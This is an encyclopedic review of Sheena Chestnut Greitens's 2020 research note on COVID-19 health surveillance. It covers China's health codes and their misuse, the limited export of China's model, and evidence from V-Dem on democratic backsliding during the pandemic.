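# Sheena Chestnut Greitens on surveillance, security and liberal democracy after COVID-19

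## The article and the question it asks

*Surveillance, Security, and Liberal Democracy in the Post-COVID World* is a research note by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, published online by the international relations journal International Organization on 18 November 2020. It examines health surveillance, the collection of data on people's infections, contacts and movements to control disease. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments collected this data through mobile phones. China did so early, fed the data into its policing, and held up the results as an example to other countries. Greitens asked whether China's way of governing would spread, and whether pandemic surveillance would weaken democracy elsewhere. She concluded that much depended on the laws and institutions a country had before the virus arrived.

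Greitens studies authoritarian politics and internal security, mostly in East Asia, and teaches at the University of Texas at Austin. Her first book, *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), compared repression in Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines during the Cold War, according to her university profile (Asia Policy Program, *Sheena Chestnut Greitens*). The 2020 article discusses all three countries again, with Taiwan and South Korea as its main examples of democracies that used surveillance heavily and stayed democratic.

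### An invited article, written early

The editors of International Organization and a guest editor, Michael Horowitz, invited Greitens and other scholars to write about the pandemic for an online supplement, with support from Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The supplement, dated December 2020, has eleven articles on subjects from border controls to populism. Reviewers signed their comments, the authors discussed one another's drafts at an online workshop, and the editorial team judged the revised versions.

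In their August 2020 introduction, Perry World House's *IO COVID-19 Online Supplemental Issue*, the editors acknowledged that it was much too soon to answer the big questions with "the rigor we typically require in social science journals". They wanted pieces of under 8,000 words on what could be learned from theory, history and early data, written so that students could read them. Greitens's contribution fits that brief. She ran no statistical test of her own and drew on statutes, news reports, Chinese official statements and other people's democracy ratings. Although her title refers to the "post-COVID world", her evidence comes from the opening phase of the crisis. She described the period as the pandemic's first nine months, but much of the evidence is older, including the global ratings of democratic violations, which date from the end of June 2020.

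The argument may also have changed between draft and publication. In August the editors summarized the draft as suggesting that the pandemic would speed up the adoption of health surveillance in China and globally, which could add to democratic backsliding. In the published version, Greitens gave surveillance only a limited role in that backsliding. The supplement's opening article, *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (Stasavage 2020), also cited the draft under a different title, "Surveillance, Security, and Democracy in a Post-COVID-19 World", without the word "liberal". A one-sentence summary and a working title are weak evidence, and the editors may simply have oversimplified her argument. Still, both differences would make sense if Greitens sharpened the distinction between liberalism and democracy during revision, since the final text relies heavily on it.

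### The alarm of spring 2020

More than eighty countries adopted emergency policies in the months after the outbreak in Wuhan, according to a tracker by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law that Greitens consulted at the end of May 2020. That number covers emergency measures of every sort, not only surveillance. Some governments confined people to their homes, others kept restrictions lighter and relied on intensive monitoring and contact tracing, and others combined the two approaches.

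Some researchers did count surveillance measures specifically. Democracy Digest's *Techno nationalism fueling digital authoritarians* reported figures that Samuel Woodhams of the privacy group Top10VPN had collected by July 2020: 50 countries had introduced contact-tracing apps and 35 had adopted other kinds of digital tracking. Many of these countries were democracies. A later review of the literature from the pandemic's first year, *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, found that more than 90 countries and regions had used digital technologies in response to the pandemic, but it also included tools for monitoring symptoms and delivering health care.

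Commentators had two main worries. One was that leaders would use the emergency to grab power. In *How Will the Coronavirus Reshape Democracy and Governance Globally?*, published on 6 April 2020, Brown, Brechenmacher and Carothers (2020) counted more than fifty declared states of emergency and pointed to Hungary, where a new law let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree with no time limit. They feared harsher repression in closed political systems, faster decline in flawed democracies and stronger executives everywhere. They listed surveillance as one of four dangers, alongside the concentration of power, curbs on speech and bans on protest. They did not think surveillance was antidemocratic in itself, but they feared that governments would abuse it without oversight, a view close to the one Greitens reached.

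The other worry was about the surveillance itself, and whether it would ever go away. Greitens cited a Wall Street Journal piece of 27 March by Carrie Cordero and Richard Fontaine whose headline was "Health Surveillance is Here to Stay". She also cited an essay by Nicholas Wright, *Coronavirus and the Future of Surveillance*, which the magazine Majalla reprinted. Wright's comparison was with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States and other democracies expanded surveillance for the long term. Wright expected COVID-19 to reshape digital surveillance across the world in a similar way, and warned that authoritarian competitors stood ready to offer their own model if democracies failed to produce one. (Wright was not asking democracies to do without surveillance. The essay called for a "democratic" kind.)

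Others went further. In July 2020 Clark (2020), in *COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments*, sketched a scenario for 2025 in which cheap surveillance technology had become a greater threat to democracy than any rival ideology. Clark wrote the scenario as an exercise for a forecasting project, to describe a possibility to watch for. Surber (2020), in *Corona pan(dem)ic*, feared that the emergency measures might be the transition to "a world of global surveillance". *The Razor's Edge* (2020), a think-tank report from the Center for a New American Security, made finer distinctions, describing the pandemic as accelerating digital surveillance everywhere, but in different ways in repressive regimes, open societies and the countries between them.

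The outbreak began in China, so the first example of a national response came from the world's largest autocracy. China was already building an ambitious surveillance state at home, selling the technology abroad and taking a leading role in setting technical standards for it. In April 2020, in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, Greitens had reported that countries of strategic importance to Beijing were more likely than others to adopt Chinese surveillance platforms, as were countries with high crime rates. Chinese ambition could explain only part of the market, because buyers had motives of their own.

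She also noted that the pandemic was changing ideas of what counts as a security threat. In an April 2020 survey, most Americans rated infectious disease as a greater threat to their country than terrorism, the spread of nuclear weapons or the rise of China. People who see a disease that way may well accept security measures against it that they would otherwise refuse.

### Liberalism, democracy and the kinds of regime

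The argument depends on a distinction between liberalism and democracy, which everyday speech often blurs. Liberalism, as Greitens uses the term, is roughly the protection of individual rights such as privacy, movement and speech against the state. Democracy is rule through competitive elections and public participation, with leaders whom voters and institutions can hold to account. A government can damage one and largely spare the other. Taiwan reduced its citizens' privacy when it linked health insurance records to immigration and customs data to find likely cases, but courts and legislators could still review what it did. Bolivia harmed democracy when it postponed its elections, a step that didn't require tracking anyone's phone.

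Greitens never formally defines liberalism, so readers have to infer its meaning from her examples. In a footnote, she says that typical conceptions of democracy include at least participation, competition and civil liberties. By that definition, a state that tracks everyone's movements has already harmed democracy to some degree, whatever happens at the next election. Her finding that surveillance did little harm to democracies therefore works best if democracy is defined more narrowly, by whether elections, legislatures, courts and public scrutiny still function. The finding does not mean that privacy was unharmed, and she says outright that democracies did not avoid trade-offs over personal data.

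Greitens's labels for political systems mark points along a range. Consolidated democracies, at one end, have well-established elections, courts and limits on the executive. Autocracies, at the other, have rulers who face no election they could realistically lose, though some, called electoral autocracies, still hold elections. Hybrid regimes lie in between and mix democratic elections with authoritarian practice. Democratic erosion is gradual movement away from democracy, as elections, rights or checks on the executive weaken.

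The lines between types of regime are not sharp, and scholars classify some countries differently. Greitens discusses the Philippines under Rodrigo Duterte alongside Hungary, as a country whose democracy had raised concerns before the virus. Stasavage notes that Varieties of Democracy, a research project that rates political systems, already classed the Philippines as an electoral autocracy. These classifications matter because the claim that consolidated democracies held up well depends partly on which countries are included. If a country counts as a consolidated democracy because it has strong courts and a constrained executive, it is unsurprising that those courts and constraints worked.

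### What Greitens argues

Greitens argues that the pandemic strengthened a system of surveillance and social control that China's Communist Party had been building for years, because health data flowed into the system and the police took a central role in the response. China's economic weight and position in international organizations could help parts of the system spread abroad, but she expected this spread to be limited because few other governments have the institutions to copy all of it. The democracies that weakened elsewhere in 2020 were usually weak already, and the damage came mostly from measures other than surveillance, such as emergency decrees, censorship or abuses by the security forces. Consolidated democracies also used surveillance extensively, but they generally limited it by law, kept it proportionate and temporary, and left it open to democratic review.

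Greitens expected democracies and autocracies to differ in whether emergency surveillance became entrenched, meaning that it outlasted the emergency or was put to other uses. She took the general worry about entrenchment seriously and acknowledged evidence from past crises that emergency powers are hard to roll back. But she argued that "surveillance is not synonymous with autocracy". In China, local authorities were already proposing to keep health tracking on smartphones permanently. In Taiwan and South Korea, she pointed to rules requiring the government to delete the data.

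These claims rest on different kinds of support. Her account of China described events that had mostly happened by the summer of 2020. Her claim that China's model would spread only to a limited extent was largely a forecast, based on earlier research on how policies travel between countries. Her account of weak democracies relied on early ratings and a judgement about causes, and she warned that it was "tricky" to know which trends would have appeared without the pandemic. Her claim about consolidated democracies drew on a modest number of cases, mainly Taiwan and South Korea, at a time when promises to delete data had not yet been fulfilled. She left the question of which safeguards would prove effective over the medium and longer term to future research.

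### Reception

How widely other scholars have used the article is unclear. EconPapers, an index of economics research, showed two citations in March 2025. It counts only citations from works in its own collection, so the full count for a political science article is probably well above two.

The confirmed citations of Greitens are passing references by scholars in political science and international relations. Stasavage cited the draft twice, once for the history of the Chinese policing term behind "prevention and control" and once for examples of governments abusing emergency powers. But Stasavage had taken part in the same workshop, so these citations are little evidence of the article's reach beyond the supplement.

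No article-length reply to Greitens seems to exist. The nearest thing to a counter-argument is an essay by Maati and Švedkauskas (2021), *Long-term Prescription?*, which was not written in response to her. It reviewed reports of digital surveillance from July 2020 to September 2021 and concluded that such surveillance was becoming normal across different types of regime, including democracies. Maati and Švedkauskas called their evidence anecdotal, but it starts at about the point where much of Greitens's stops, and it includes cases in which governments went back on assurances about how they would use the data. They mention Greitens once, in a list of observers concerned about breaches of privacy, and leave out her view that consolidated democracies had, so far, handled surveillance rather well.

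## China's "prevention and control" model and whether it would spread

### A policing term becomes a health term

The Chinese government called its response to COVID-19 *fangkong*, or "prevention and control". The word means stopping a threat before it spreads, and officials use it for crime and unrest as well as disease. *Surveillance, Security, and Liberal Democracy in the Post-COVID World* traces the term to policing, where Tao Siju used it as minister of public security in the mid-1990s.

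Greitens and the China scholar Julian Gewirtz had described more of this history in a July 2020 Foreign Affairs essay, "China's Troubling Vision for the Future of Public Health". Greitens and Gewirtz (2020) gave the example of Dalian, which in March 2000 set aside 450 million yuan over seven years for public security. Its government wanted a larger fangkong system to combat pornography, gambling, fugitives and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. By 2001 state media were applying the word to HIV/AIDS, and it became standard in later epidemics, including SARS in 2003 and swine flu in 2009. Under Xi Jinping, president since 2013, the term returned to prominence in domestic security. Xi's predecessors had preferred "stability maintenance", which officials under Xi compared to treating symptoms but not the cause.

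Security officials also used medical language. Meng Jianzhu, then the internal security chief, spoke of immunizing society early against harmful infections. In Xinjiang, where the state detained more than a million Uyghurs and members of other minorities, a Communist Youth League recording described detainees as infected with extremism and the camps as hospitals.

The use of the term fangkong ("prevention and control") for both policing and disease is weak evidence of a link between them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has both words in its name too, and Greitens and Gewirtz acknowledged that budgets, bureaucratic politics and public opinion also shape what becomes of a slogan. Stronger evidence is that China's disease campaign relied on a neighbourhood network that a policing directive had helped to build. In *Grid Meets Web*, Patricia Thornton describes how Chinese cities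 divided their neighbourhoods into "grids" of roughly 10,000 square metres, each with staff who collected data on residents, settled disputes and delivered services. In 2015 a central directive on the fangkong system for public order told local governments to have grids in place by 2020. Within a day of the Wuhan lockdown, the National Health Commission ordered local governments to fight the virus through the same grids.

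### How the health code worked

The health code was a phone app that gave each person a colour that determined where they could go. Tencent and Alibaba developed the first versions with local governments in Shenzhen and Hangzhou in early February 2020, adapting systems that technology firms already used to manage their own employees. Thornton describes how a person's data moved through the system.

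Users registered with a national identity number and reported on their own health. The system added location records from public transport, phone masts and the QR codes that people scanned at entrances. Local government departments supplied much of the other data, such as where confirmed cases were concentrated. An algorithm then assigned each user a colour. Green allowed free movement, yellow meant a week of isolation and red meant two weeks of quarantine. People with a yellow or red code needed a series of negative tests to return to green.

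No law clearly required people to use the app, but it was nearly impossible to live without it. Grid workers checked codes at the entrances to public places, and people needed a green code to board a train or, in some cities, to enter a supermarket.

The data also reached the police. Thornton cites a New York Times analysis of the Hangzhou version, which found that once a user granted access to their data, the software sent their location, city and an identifying number to a server the police controlled. In December 2022 an Associated Press investigation by Burke, Federman and colleagues, *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance*, described procurement documents for an upgrade that the police in Heilongjiang province wanted. It would let them search the test results of anyone in China in real time.

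All this, along with the health code's design, fits Greitens's claim that surveillance merged public health into China's existing system of social control. The health code showed guards whether to let someone in, whereas the contact-tracing apps built on Apple's and Google's software notified users when they had probably been near an infected person and left them to act on it.

The system was more fragmented than the single data architecture Greitens describes. Cities and provinces ran separate codes that often did not recognize one another, and people complained of "one person, six codes". Qi Tongjun, a data official in Hangzhou, said local departments didn't want to share their data because of the power it gave them. The rules varied too. In 2022, a Chinese news outlet tried to find out what turned a code yellow and found no clear standard across localities. In Suzhou, officials had the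 algorithm changed so they could mark the city's 8 million migrant workers as provisionally safe and easily revoke that status. Local control made the system hard to use nationally, but it gave local officials a great deal of discretion over individuals.

### The red codes in Henan

In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their money. Local media put the frozen deposits at 40 billion yuan. Depositors protested in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in May, and more set out for the city in June. One of them, Xu Zhihao, had tested negative for COVID-19 in Tianjin before taking the train. Xu scanned the code at Zhengzhou station and got a red health code. The police took Xu to quarantine in a basement with three other people who had also come about their money.

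The city's Communist Party discipline commission found that 1,317 people had received red codes in this way. Phoebe Zhang reported in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that 446 of them had reached Zhengzhou and tried to enter it, while the other 871 had scanned the code from elsewhere. The commission blamed officials in charge of "social control" within the city's COVID-19 task force. Two officials gave the instruction, and according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, one of them was also a senior official on the party commission that oversees the police and courts. They passed the instruction to two officials responsible for social stability and health codes, and to a deputy manager of the city's big data company.

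This is a very direct test of Greitens's claim, and it came nineteen months after she published. The epidemic task force already had a social-control branch, and its members could reach the people who ran the codes. A false diagnosis was enough to stop a protester at the station, so nobody had to hack a medical database or build a new tool.

The case doesn't show that Beijing intended the codes for this purpose. The authorities punished five officials after an outcry that even the nationalist commentator Hu Xijin joined. Zhang Zhihao (2022) reported in *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only* that Lei Zhenglong, a National Health Commission official, said the codes were for epidemic control only. So the central government treated the episode as an abuse, at least publicly. But in July, after the punishments, Sixth Tone reported that red codes were still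 appearing on depositors' phones.

### What remained after zero-COVID

In her 2020 article, Greitens noted proposals to make health tracking permanent. But China abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, after protests in several major cities. The government shut down the national travel code, and people soon no longer had to scan a health code to enter shops and offices.

Chinese cities handled the data and the software behind it differently. The central government let local officials decide what to do with the records, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Messy Afterlife of China's Covid Data* (2023). Wuxi held a public ceremony in March 2023 to destroy a billion pieces of personal data, with an outside auditor and a notary present. Gan's *Chinese city claims to have destroyed 1 billion pieces of personal data* reports that the city's police announced the destruction and that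 the billion was only a first batch. Shanghai turned its health code into a permanent city code.

In February 2023 Guangdong province promised to delete all the data from its health code app, according to Vanessa Cai's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code data*. But five months earlier its police had launched a "residence code", which links identity numbers to addresses and lets people enter libraries, museums and hospitals. Thornton thinks the residence code in effect replaced the health code, and that few places followed Wuxi's example.

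Public opposition set some limits. In September 2020, Suzhou's government tried to extend its health code into a "civilization code" that scored residents on traffic behaviour and volunteering. It withdrew the scheme after three days of online ridicule and anger.

In 2025 the National People's Congress wrote limits on disease control into two laws. The revised infectious disease law, *中华人民共和国传染病防治法* (2025), bars the use of personal information collected for disease control for any other purpose. It also requires officials to choose the measures that least harm people's rights, and lets people challenge those measures in court. *中华人民共和国突发公共卫生事件应对法* (2025), which covers public health emergencies, requires officials to delete personal data promptly once an emergency ends. The Henan red codes would clearly be illegal under these rules.

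Yet both laws keep the link between health and security that Greitens described. The disease law lists national security and social stability among its aims, has health departments share outbreak information with the police, and gives neighbourhood committees a role in epidemic control. People who file a complaint against their quarantine must stay in it while the government considers the complaint. The emergency law places emergency response under Xi's "comprehensive national security concept", a doctrine that puts the party's political security first. The operative provisions of the two laws do not mention health codes, so neither law explicitly authorizes or forbids using them again.

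The effect of the new protections will depend on enforcement, which the disease law leaves largely to higher levels of the same government. An earlier reform offers a discouraging precedent. Yang (2026) argues that the elaborate and expensive warning system China built after SARS failed in Wuhan because political incentives still favoured stability and control of information over warning the public.

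### Why the model might travel, and why it might not

Greitens's worry that China's model would spread abroad depends on five premises. The first is that China had a recognizable model, which combined intensive digital surveillance with police involvement and mass mobilization in neighbourhoods. The second is that it wanted others to admire that model. In June 2020 its government published a white paper offering its "prevention and control system" as experience for the world to share. The third is that China could spread the model through trade, aid and international organizations. The last two are that other governments would adopt it because of China and would be able to run it. Greitens thought the first three premises were sound and the last two doubtful.

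Greitens is most careful with the phrase "because of China". Political scientists distinguish diffusion, in which one country's policy makes the same policy more likely elsewhere, from clustering, in which countries do similar things independently because they face similar conditions. Suppose ten governments each face a large outbreak, and each has a 60 percent chance of launching a tracking app whatever China does. About six will launch one, and a map of the results will look as if the policy spread from Wuhan, although it is pure clustering. If China's example or its salesmen raise the chance to 80 percent, about eight governments will launch an app, two of them because of China. A researcher can't tell which two from the apps themselves, and so needs evidence of the influence to show diffusion, such as a contract, a training course or an official who says where the idea came from.

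Greitens considered several ways China's model might spread. Governments learn from evidence about what succeeds, often through international networks of doctors and scientists. In early 2020 American officials held weekly meetings with counterparts in India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Vietnam to compare practices. Governments also emulate countries they regard as successful, but in the clearest cases these were Taiwan and South Korea rather than China. Israel said it was modelling its surveillance on Taiwan's, and several leaders telephoned South Korea's president for advice. Mask-wearing spread around the world, but people across East Asia already wore masks, so its spread can't be credited to China.

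Markets can carry a technology where nobody admires the political system behind it. A government that already buys cameras and software from a Chinese firm may turn to the same firm for health surveillance, particularly if no competitor has a product ready. Technical standards work more slowly. Companies that write the specifications for a technology can make their own products the easy choice in later purchases. By late 2019 Chinese companies had made the only submissions on facial recognition to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for such standards, and it had approved half of them. Greitens thought that this could protect Chinese firms' access to foreign markets and make it harder to penalize them for selling tools of repression. (The agency was open to others as well. South Korea's foreign minister presented her own country's approach there in May 2020.)

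China's economic and political weight strengthened all these channels, as did the lack of a single democratic alternative with a comparable state behind it.

Greitens argued, however, that hardly any other state had the means to copy the model. China had spent years building its surveillance system before the virus arrived, and its lockdowns relied on grassroots organization that most autocracies lack. Federal systems, polarized parties and a public used to ignoring rules would get in the way elsewhere. She also drew on research showing that political practices spread more easily between similar regimes. Thornton's history of the grids supports her practical argument. China began its first grid experiment in 2004 and took more than a decade to cover the country, so no foreign government could have acquired such a system in the spring of 2020.

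### Selling policing, with or without a pandemic

Some of the evidence that seems to suggest China's pandemic model would spread predates COVID-19. The article says that Chinese companies export surveillance technology to at least eighty countries. That figure matches the 2008–2019 dataset behind Greitens's April 2020 Brookings Institution paper. The sales show that Chinese companies already had foreign buyers for surveillance technology, but not whether they ever exported a health code.

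The dataset covers policing platforms, which combine cameras, criminal records and other databases in a command centre. Huawei, the largest supplier, calls them "safe cities" and claimed more than 700 of them in over 100 countries and regions in 2018. Earlier outside counts found Chinese surveillance technology in 18 to 52 countries. Since Huawei has a commercial reason to exaggerate, Greitens put the true number of countries somewhere between the company's figure and the outside counts.

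The paper is strongest on why countries buy Chinese surveillance technology. During Xi's visit to Manila in November 2018, the Philippines agreed to a 12,000-camera system costing close to $400 million, paid for mostly by a Chinese state loan. The deal was partly a strategic export, but it also set targets that matched the Philippine government's stated goals: 15 percent less crime and a 25 percent improvement in response times. Philippine legislators still attacked the project over data security. Officials in Kenya and Ecuador also cited crime as their reason for buying. A country's level of democracy did not strongly predict adoption, and France and Germany had such projects, as did Laos and Saudi Arabia.

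On this view, demand from mayors and interior ministers matters more than any plan made in Beijing. Greitens did not go that far, since her data showed that a country's strategic importance to China also mattered. A camera network can both reduce street robbery and help the police follow an opposition candidate, but she found almost no rigorous evidence on how the platforms, once installed, affected crime or political opposition.

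*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, later examined international deals in a narrower product, facial-recognition AI. It found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import the technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest, and that imports from the United States showed no such pattern. The two studies measure different things, so they may both be right. If they are, buyers' demand drives much of the trade, and some governments buy because they want to control protest. The pattern is a correlation, and a government that fears its public might become more repressive with or without the software.

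*China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025), a more recent study of China's security exports, documents 863 training events that China provided to police and internal security forces from at least 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. The annual number rose from 14 in 2010 to 138 in 2019, fell sharply when the pandemic began, and had not returned to its pre-pandemic level. Since 2022, Chinese officials have pledged to train up to 8,000 officers, but the documented numbers fall well short. Local agencies may have missed their targets, or China may have begun to hide some of the training.

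Parts of this record match what Greitens expected in her 2020 article. She predicted that closeness to China would matter, and China's neighbours received the most training. The courses promote Chinese ideas of security along with Chinese methods. Some trained forces that protect rulers, such as the presidential guard of the Central African Republic. Others taught ordinary skills such as drug investigation, and the courses that Australians and Western Europeans attended were fairly superficial and often about language.

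The training data record the export of policing, not of a pandemic model. That export grew for a decade before COVID-19 and shrank during it, though travel restrictions alone could explain much of the fall. Greitens's forecast that few countries would copy China's response in full has held up so far. The model also became harder to recommend after December 2022, because China itself had dropped it under public pressure. Other governments could misuse pandemic technology without copying China. Burke and colleagues found that police or security agencies in Israel, India and Australia had used such tools or their data for other purposes, and that these countries' own authorities had introduced the tools.

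## Whether surveillance was what weakened democracies

Governments could damage their own democracies in 2020 without adopting China's model. Greitens thought the pandemic mostly deepened political trends already under way, and that surveillance was seldom the main cause of the damage.

### The other routes

*Surveillance, Security, and Liberal Democracy in the Post-COVID World* lists surveillance as one of many ways a government can weaken democracy in an epidemic, and Greitens counts its expansion in Israel among the events that alarmed analysts. A government can also rule by emergency decree and keep the powers afterwards, censor the press, or let police and soldiers abuse people who break a curfew. It can draw the army into civilian politics, discriminate against the sick or a minority, or postpone an election.

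Hungary is her main example of emergency decrees. The March 2020 law that let Orbán rule by decree also made some reporting on COVID-19 punishable by up to five years in prison, according to an early brief from V-Dem, the Varieties of Democracy project. The emergency ended within months, but by then a new law let the government declare future ones without parliament's approval. In November the government declared a second emergency, which had a time limit but included decree powers broad enough to be used beyond the pandemic.

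The measures reported in the Philippines also did not require health data. Greitens cites reports that Duterte gave a "shoot to kill" order and that a major broadcaster he had often criticized was closed. Edgell, Grahn and colleagues (2020), writing for V-Dem, added that security forces had locked people in dog cages for breaking distancing rules.

Postponed elections did less lasting harm than many observers feared. Kneuer and Wurster (2023), in *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, cite a count of 80 elections postponed between February 2020 and February 2022 and about twice as many held on schedule. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date.

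### What would have happened without the virus

A researcher can't blame the pandemic for a country's democratic decline without knowing how the country would have fared otherwise. Greitens uses South Korea to show how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Under President Moon Jae-in, the separation between the executive and the courts was weakening, and the government was cracking down on the civil liberties of North Korean defectors because of its policy towards the North. Both happened during the pandemic but not because of it. She did think the pandemic had worsened South Korea's already deepening political polarization, because Moon's administration blamed conservative churches for major outbreaks.

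V-Dem classed both Hungary and the Philippines as electoral autocracies in 2019. That fits Greitens's claim about existing trends well, but it makes them awkward examples of a pandemic eroding democracy, since by this measure they had stopped being democracies before the virus appeared.

Comparing neighbouring countries helps a little in working out what weakened democracies. *COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023) reviewed 94 articles from the pandemic's first two years, including work by Guasti on four Central European countries. Guasti found that democracy eroded in Hungary and, to a lesser degree, in Poland, where populist leaders used the emergency to expand their powers. It held up in the Czech Republic and, somewhat less well, in Slovakia. All four countries faced the same virus, so the virus alone can't explain the difference.

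Kneuer and Wurster largely agree with Greitens that the pandemic amplified existing weaknesses more than it created new ones. Youngs (2022) notes in *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* that the biggest falls in the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index for 2021 were in Afghanistan, Myanmar and Tunisia, and that none was related to COVID-19.

But even if the pandemic only amplified existing trends, it was still a cause of democratic decline. A leader who was already testing the courts may get much further in an emergency, and may gain support by doing so. One study in Sorsa and Kivikoski's review found that Salvadorans appeared to reward their president for defying democratic checks to impose strict health measures. That probably could not have happened in the same way without the virus.

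### What V-Dem measured

Greitens's main global evidence is the brief by Edgell and colleagues, which covers 146 countries from March to June 2020. Research assistants, usually one per country, looked for six types of violation:

- emergency measures with no time limit
- discriminatory measures
- legal limits on rights that international law never allows a state to suspend, such as freedom from torture
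- restrictions on the media
- disproportionate limits on the legislature
- abusive enforcement

They scored each type by severity, and V-Dem added up the points and rescaled the total from 0 to 1. The Philippines, El Salvador, India, Sri Lanka and Uganda each scored 0.471, above the 0.3 that marked major violations.

About two-thirds of democracies had no violations or only minor ones. Of the 89 countries with more serious violations, most were already autocracies. Media restrictions were by far the most common violation, and 83 countries imposed significant ones.

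V-Dem also published an index of the risk that a country's democracy would erode. It multiplied each country's violations score by a factor that was highest for countries in the "grey zone" between full democracy and full autocracy, where earlier research had found regimes least stable. Sri Lanka's risk score was 0.469 and Uganda's was 0.325, although their violations scores were identical. The risk index isn't independent proof that weak democracies were most at risk, because its formula, unlike that of the violations index, assumes they were.

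The picture looked worse by December 2020. Kolvani, Pillai and colleagues (2020) reported that only about 55 percent of democracies had no or minor violations. The magazine New Statesman (2021) described the same finding as "worrying violations" in nearly half the world's democracies. It also named the United States, Poland and the Czech Republic as places where democracy had declined significantly, which is hard to reconcile with Guasti's finding that Czech democracy was resilient.

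The fall from two-thirds to 55 percent does not show that democracies were getting worse, because V-Dem had added a seventh type of violation, official disinformation, and changed the cut-offs between categories. It also gave each country its worst score since March, so a government that broke the rules in April and stopped in June was still counted as a violator. In the last quarter of 2020, 18 democracies had more than minor violations, compared with 30 over the whole period. The brief's figures imply a total of about 67 democracies, so nearly three-quarters had no more than minor violations in that quarter.

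The data end on 30 June 2021, according to V-Dem's Pandemic Backsliding Project, which collected them. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) found in *Pandemic Backsliding* that violations tended to come early and then decline. Youngs reports that 83 countries had no or minor violations in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier. But 44 countries, including 14 democracies, had major violations at some point during the full period. The true numbers may be higher, because coders were told to choose the less severe score when in doubt, as Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues explain on the project's dashboard, *Pandemic Backsliding*.

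### Democracy, the rule of law and violations

Statistical studies moderately support the idea that stronger democracies behaved better. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) compared violations in 144 countries with how liberal and democratic each country had been in 2019. The rank correlation was −0.55, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that a more democratic country always had fewer violations. This moderate relationship had many exceptions and did not hold among the least democratic countries.

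Sorsa and Kivikoski's review summarizes two further studies. In a global sample, Lewkowicz and colleagues found that a stronger rule of law and more electoral democracy went with a lower risk of backsliding. In a study of 34 European countries, Engler and colleagues found that those with better democracies in normal times were more reluctant to adopt measures that conflicted with democratic principles. The review gives the direction of both effects but not their size. Both studies drew on V-Dem's violations index, so they are less independent of Greitens's evidence than they may seem.

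Breaking the rules did not visibly save lives either. Edgell and colleagues (2021) found no significant relationship between a country's overall violations and its reported COVID-19 deaths (p = 0.52). Governments that restrict the press can hide deaths, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it weakens the excuse that the emergency left leaders no choice.

### What the scores leave out

None of V-Dem's seven types of violation, including the one added to the original six, is a loss of privacy. The 2021 article says the index uses 15 indicators and names 14 of them in a table. Those 14 cover matters such as police violence, limits on the legislature and the harassment of journalists, but none concerns location tracking, health records or access to personal data. Any fifteenth would also have to fit one of the seven types. Surveillance could therefore affect a score only indirectly, for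 example if a government used it to discriminate against a minority.

South Korea tracked people in quarantine through their phones, and V-Dem recorded no violations there in the first months of the pandemic. Taiwan, which also relied heavily on digital surveillance, had no recorded violations from March to December 2020. Greitens takes good scores like these as a sign that democracies can use surveillance safely. The scores do show that surveillance can coexist with a working legislature and a free press, but they can't show that it did little harm to privacy, because V-Dem didn't measure that.

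The index also leaves out some of the other routes on Greitens's list. V-Dem did not count postponed elections as violations, because it was not always clear how to hold a safe vote. It counted lockdowns only if they were indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. Greitens mentions in a footnote that an early version of the index included limits on elections and on judicial oversight, but the version she used did not.

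Greitens's claim that surveillance played a limited part in democratic decline rests mostly on her reading of individual countries. That reading is convincing for Hungary and the Philippines, where the decrees and the violence are easy to see, but the claim is less secure as a general rule. A proper test would compare countries that used heavy surveillance with otherwise similar countries that used little, to see whether their elections, courts and press later fared differently.

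### Separating liberalism from democracy

This gap in the data strengthens Greitens's proposal that researchers study the pandemic's effects on liberalism and on democracy separately. If privacy shrank while elections and courts kept working, a single score for "liberal democracy" might not show either fact.

Greitens only partly separates liberalism from democracy, because she never assesses the effects on liberalism on their own. She judges Taiwan and South Korea by whether they avoided democratic erosion. Her evidence also mixes the two. V-Dem's list puts torture and discrimination next to limits on parliament, and her comparison of Asian countries uses ratings of liberal democracy as a whole.

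The 2021 article by Edgell and colleagues uses a framework from the political scientist Marlies Glasius to distinguish "illiberal" practices, which infringe on personal autonomy and dignity, from "authoritarian" ones, which sabotage accountability. It classifies discrimination, breaches of absolute rights and abusive enforcement as illiberal, and emergency powers without a time limit, curbs on the legislature and official disinformation as authoritarian. Restrictions on the media count as both.

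Authoritarian practices were more common than illiberal ones. Fifty-one countries had emergency measures with no time limit, while 24 had discriminatory measures and 11 breached absolute rights. This result depends on what V-Dem counted, however. If it had treated compulsory phone tracking as an infringement of autonomy, the illiberal total would have been higher, perhaps much higher.

The line between limiting personal freedom and weakening democratic accountability may not be firm. Poland's government used the pandemic to restrict assembly and protest, which limited a personal freedom and made it harder for people to hold the government to account. Sorsa and Kivikoski note that theories of democracy classify limits on movement differently, depending on whether they emphasize citizens' rights or participation. Surveillance could also affect both freedom and accountability if people stayed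 away from a protest because they expected the police to see where their phones had been.

### Did liberal democracies turn illiberal?

Some scholars think the damage went well beyond weak democracies. Anisin (2024), in *Authoritarian Liberal Surveillance and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, studied the responses of 54 liberal democracies and found "widespread illiberal practices". Anisin argues that many of these countries underwent a "metamorphosis" rooted in authoritarian liberalism, in which a strong state protects market policies from democratic pressure, and in surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from personal data, which was well established before 2020. On this account, the danger came from inside liberal democracies, and strong institutions did not guarantee protection against it.

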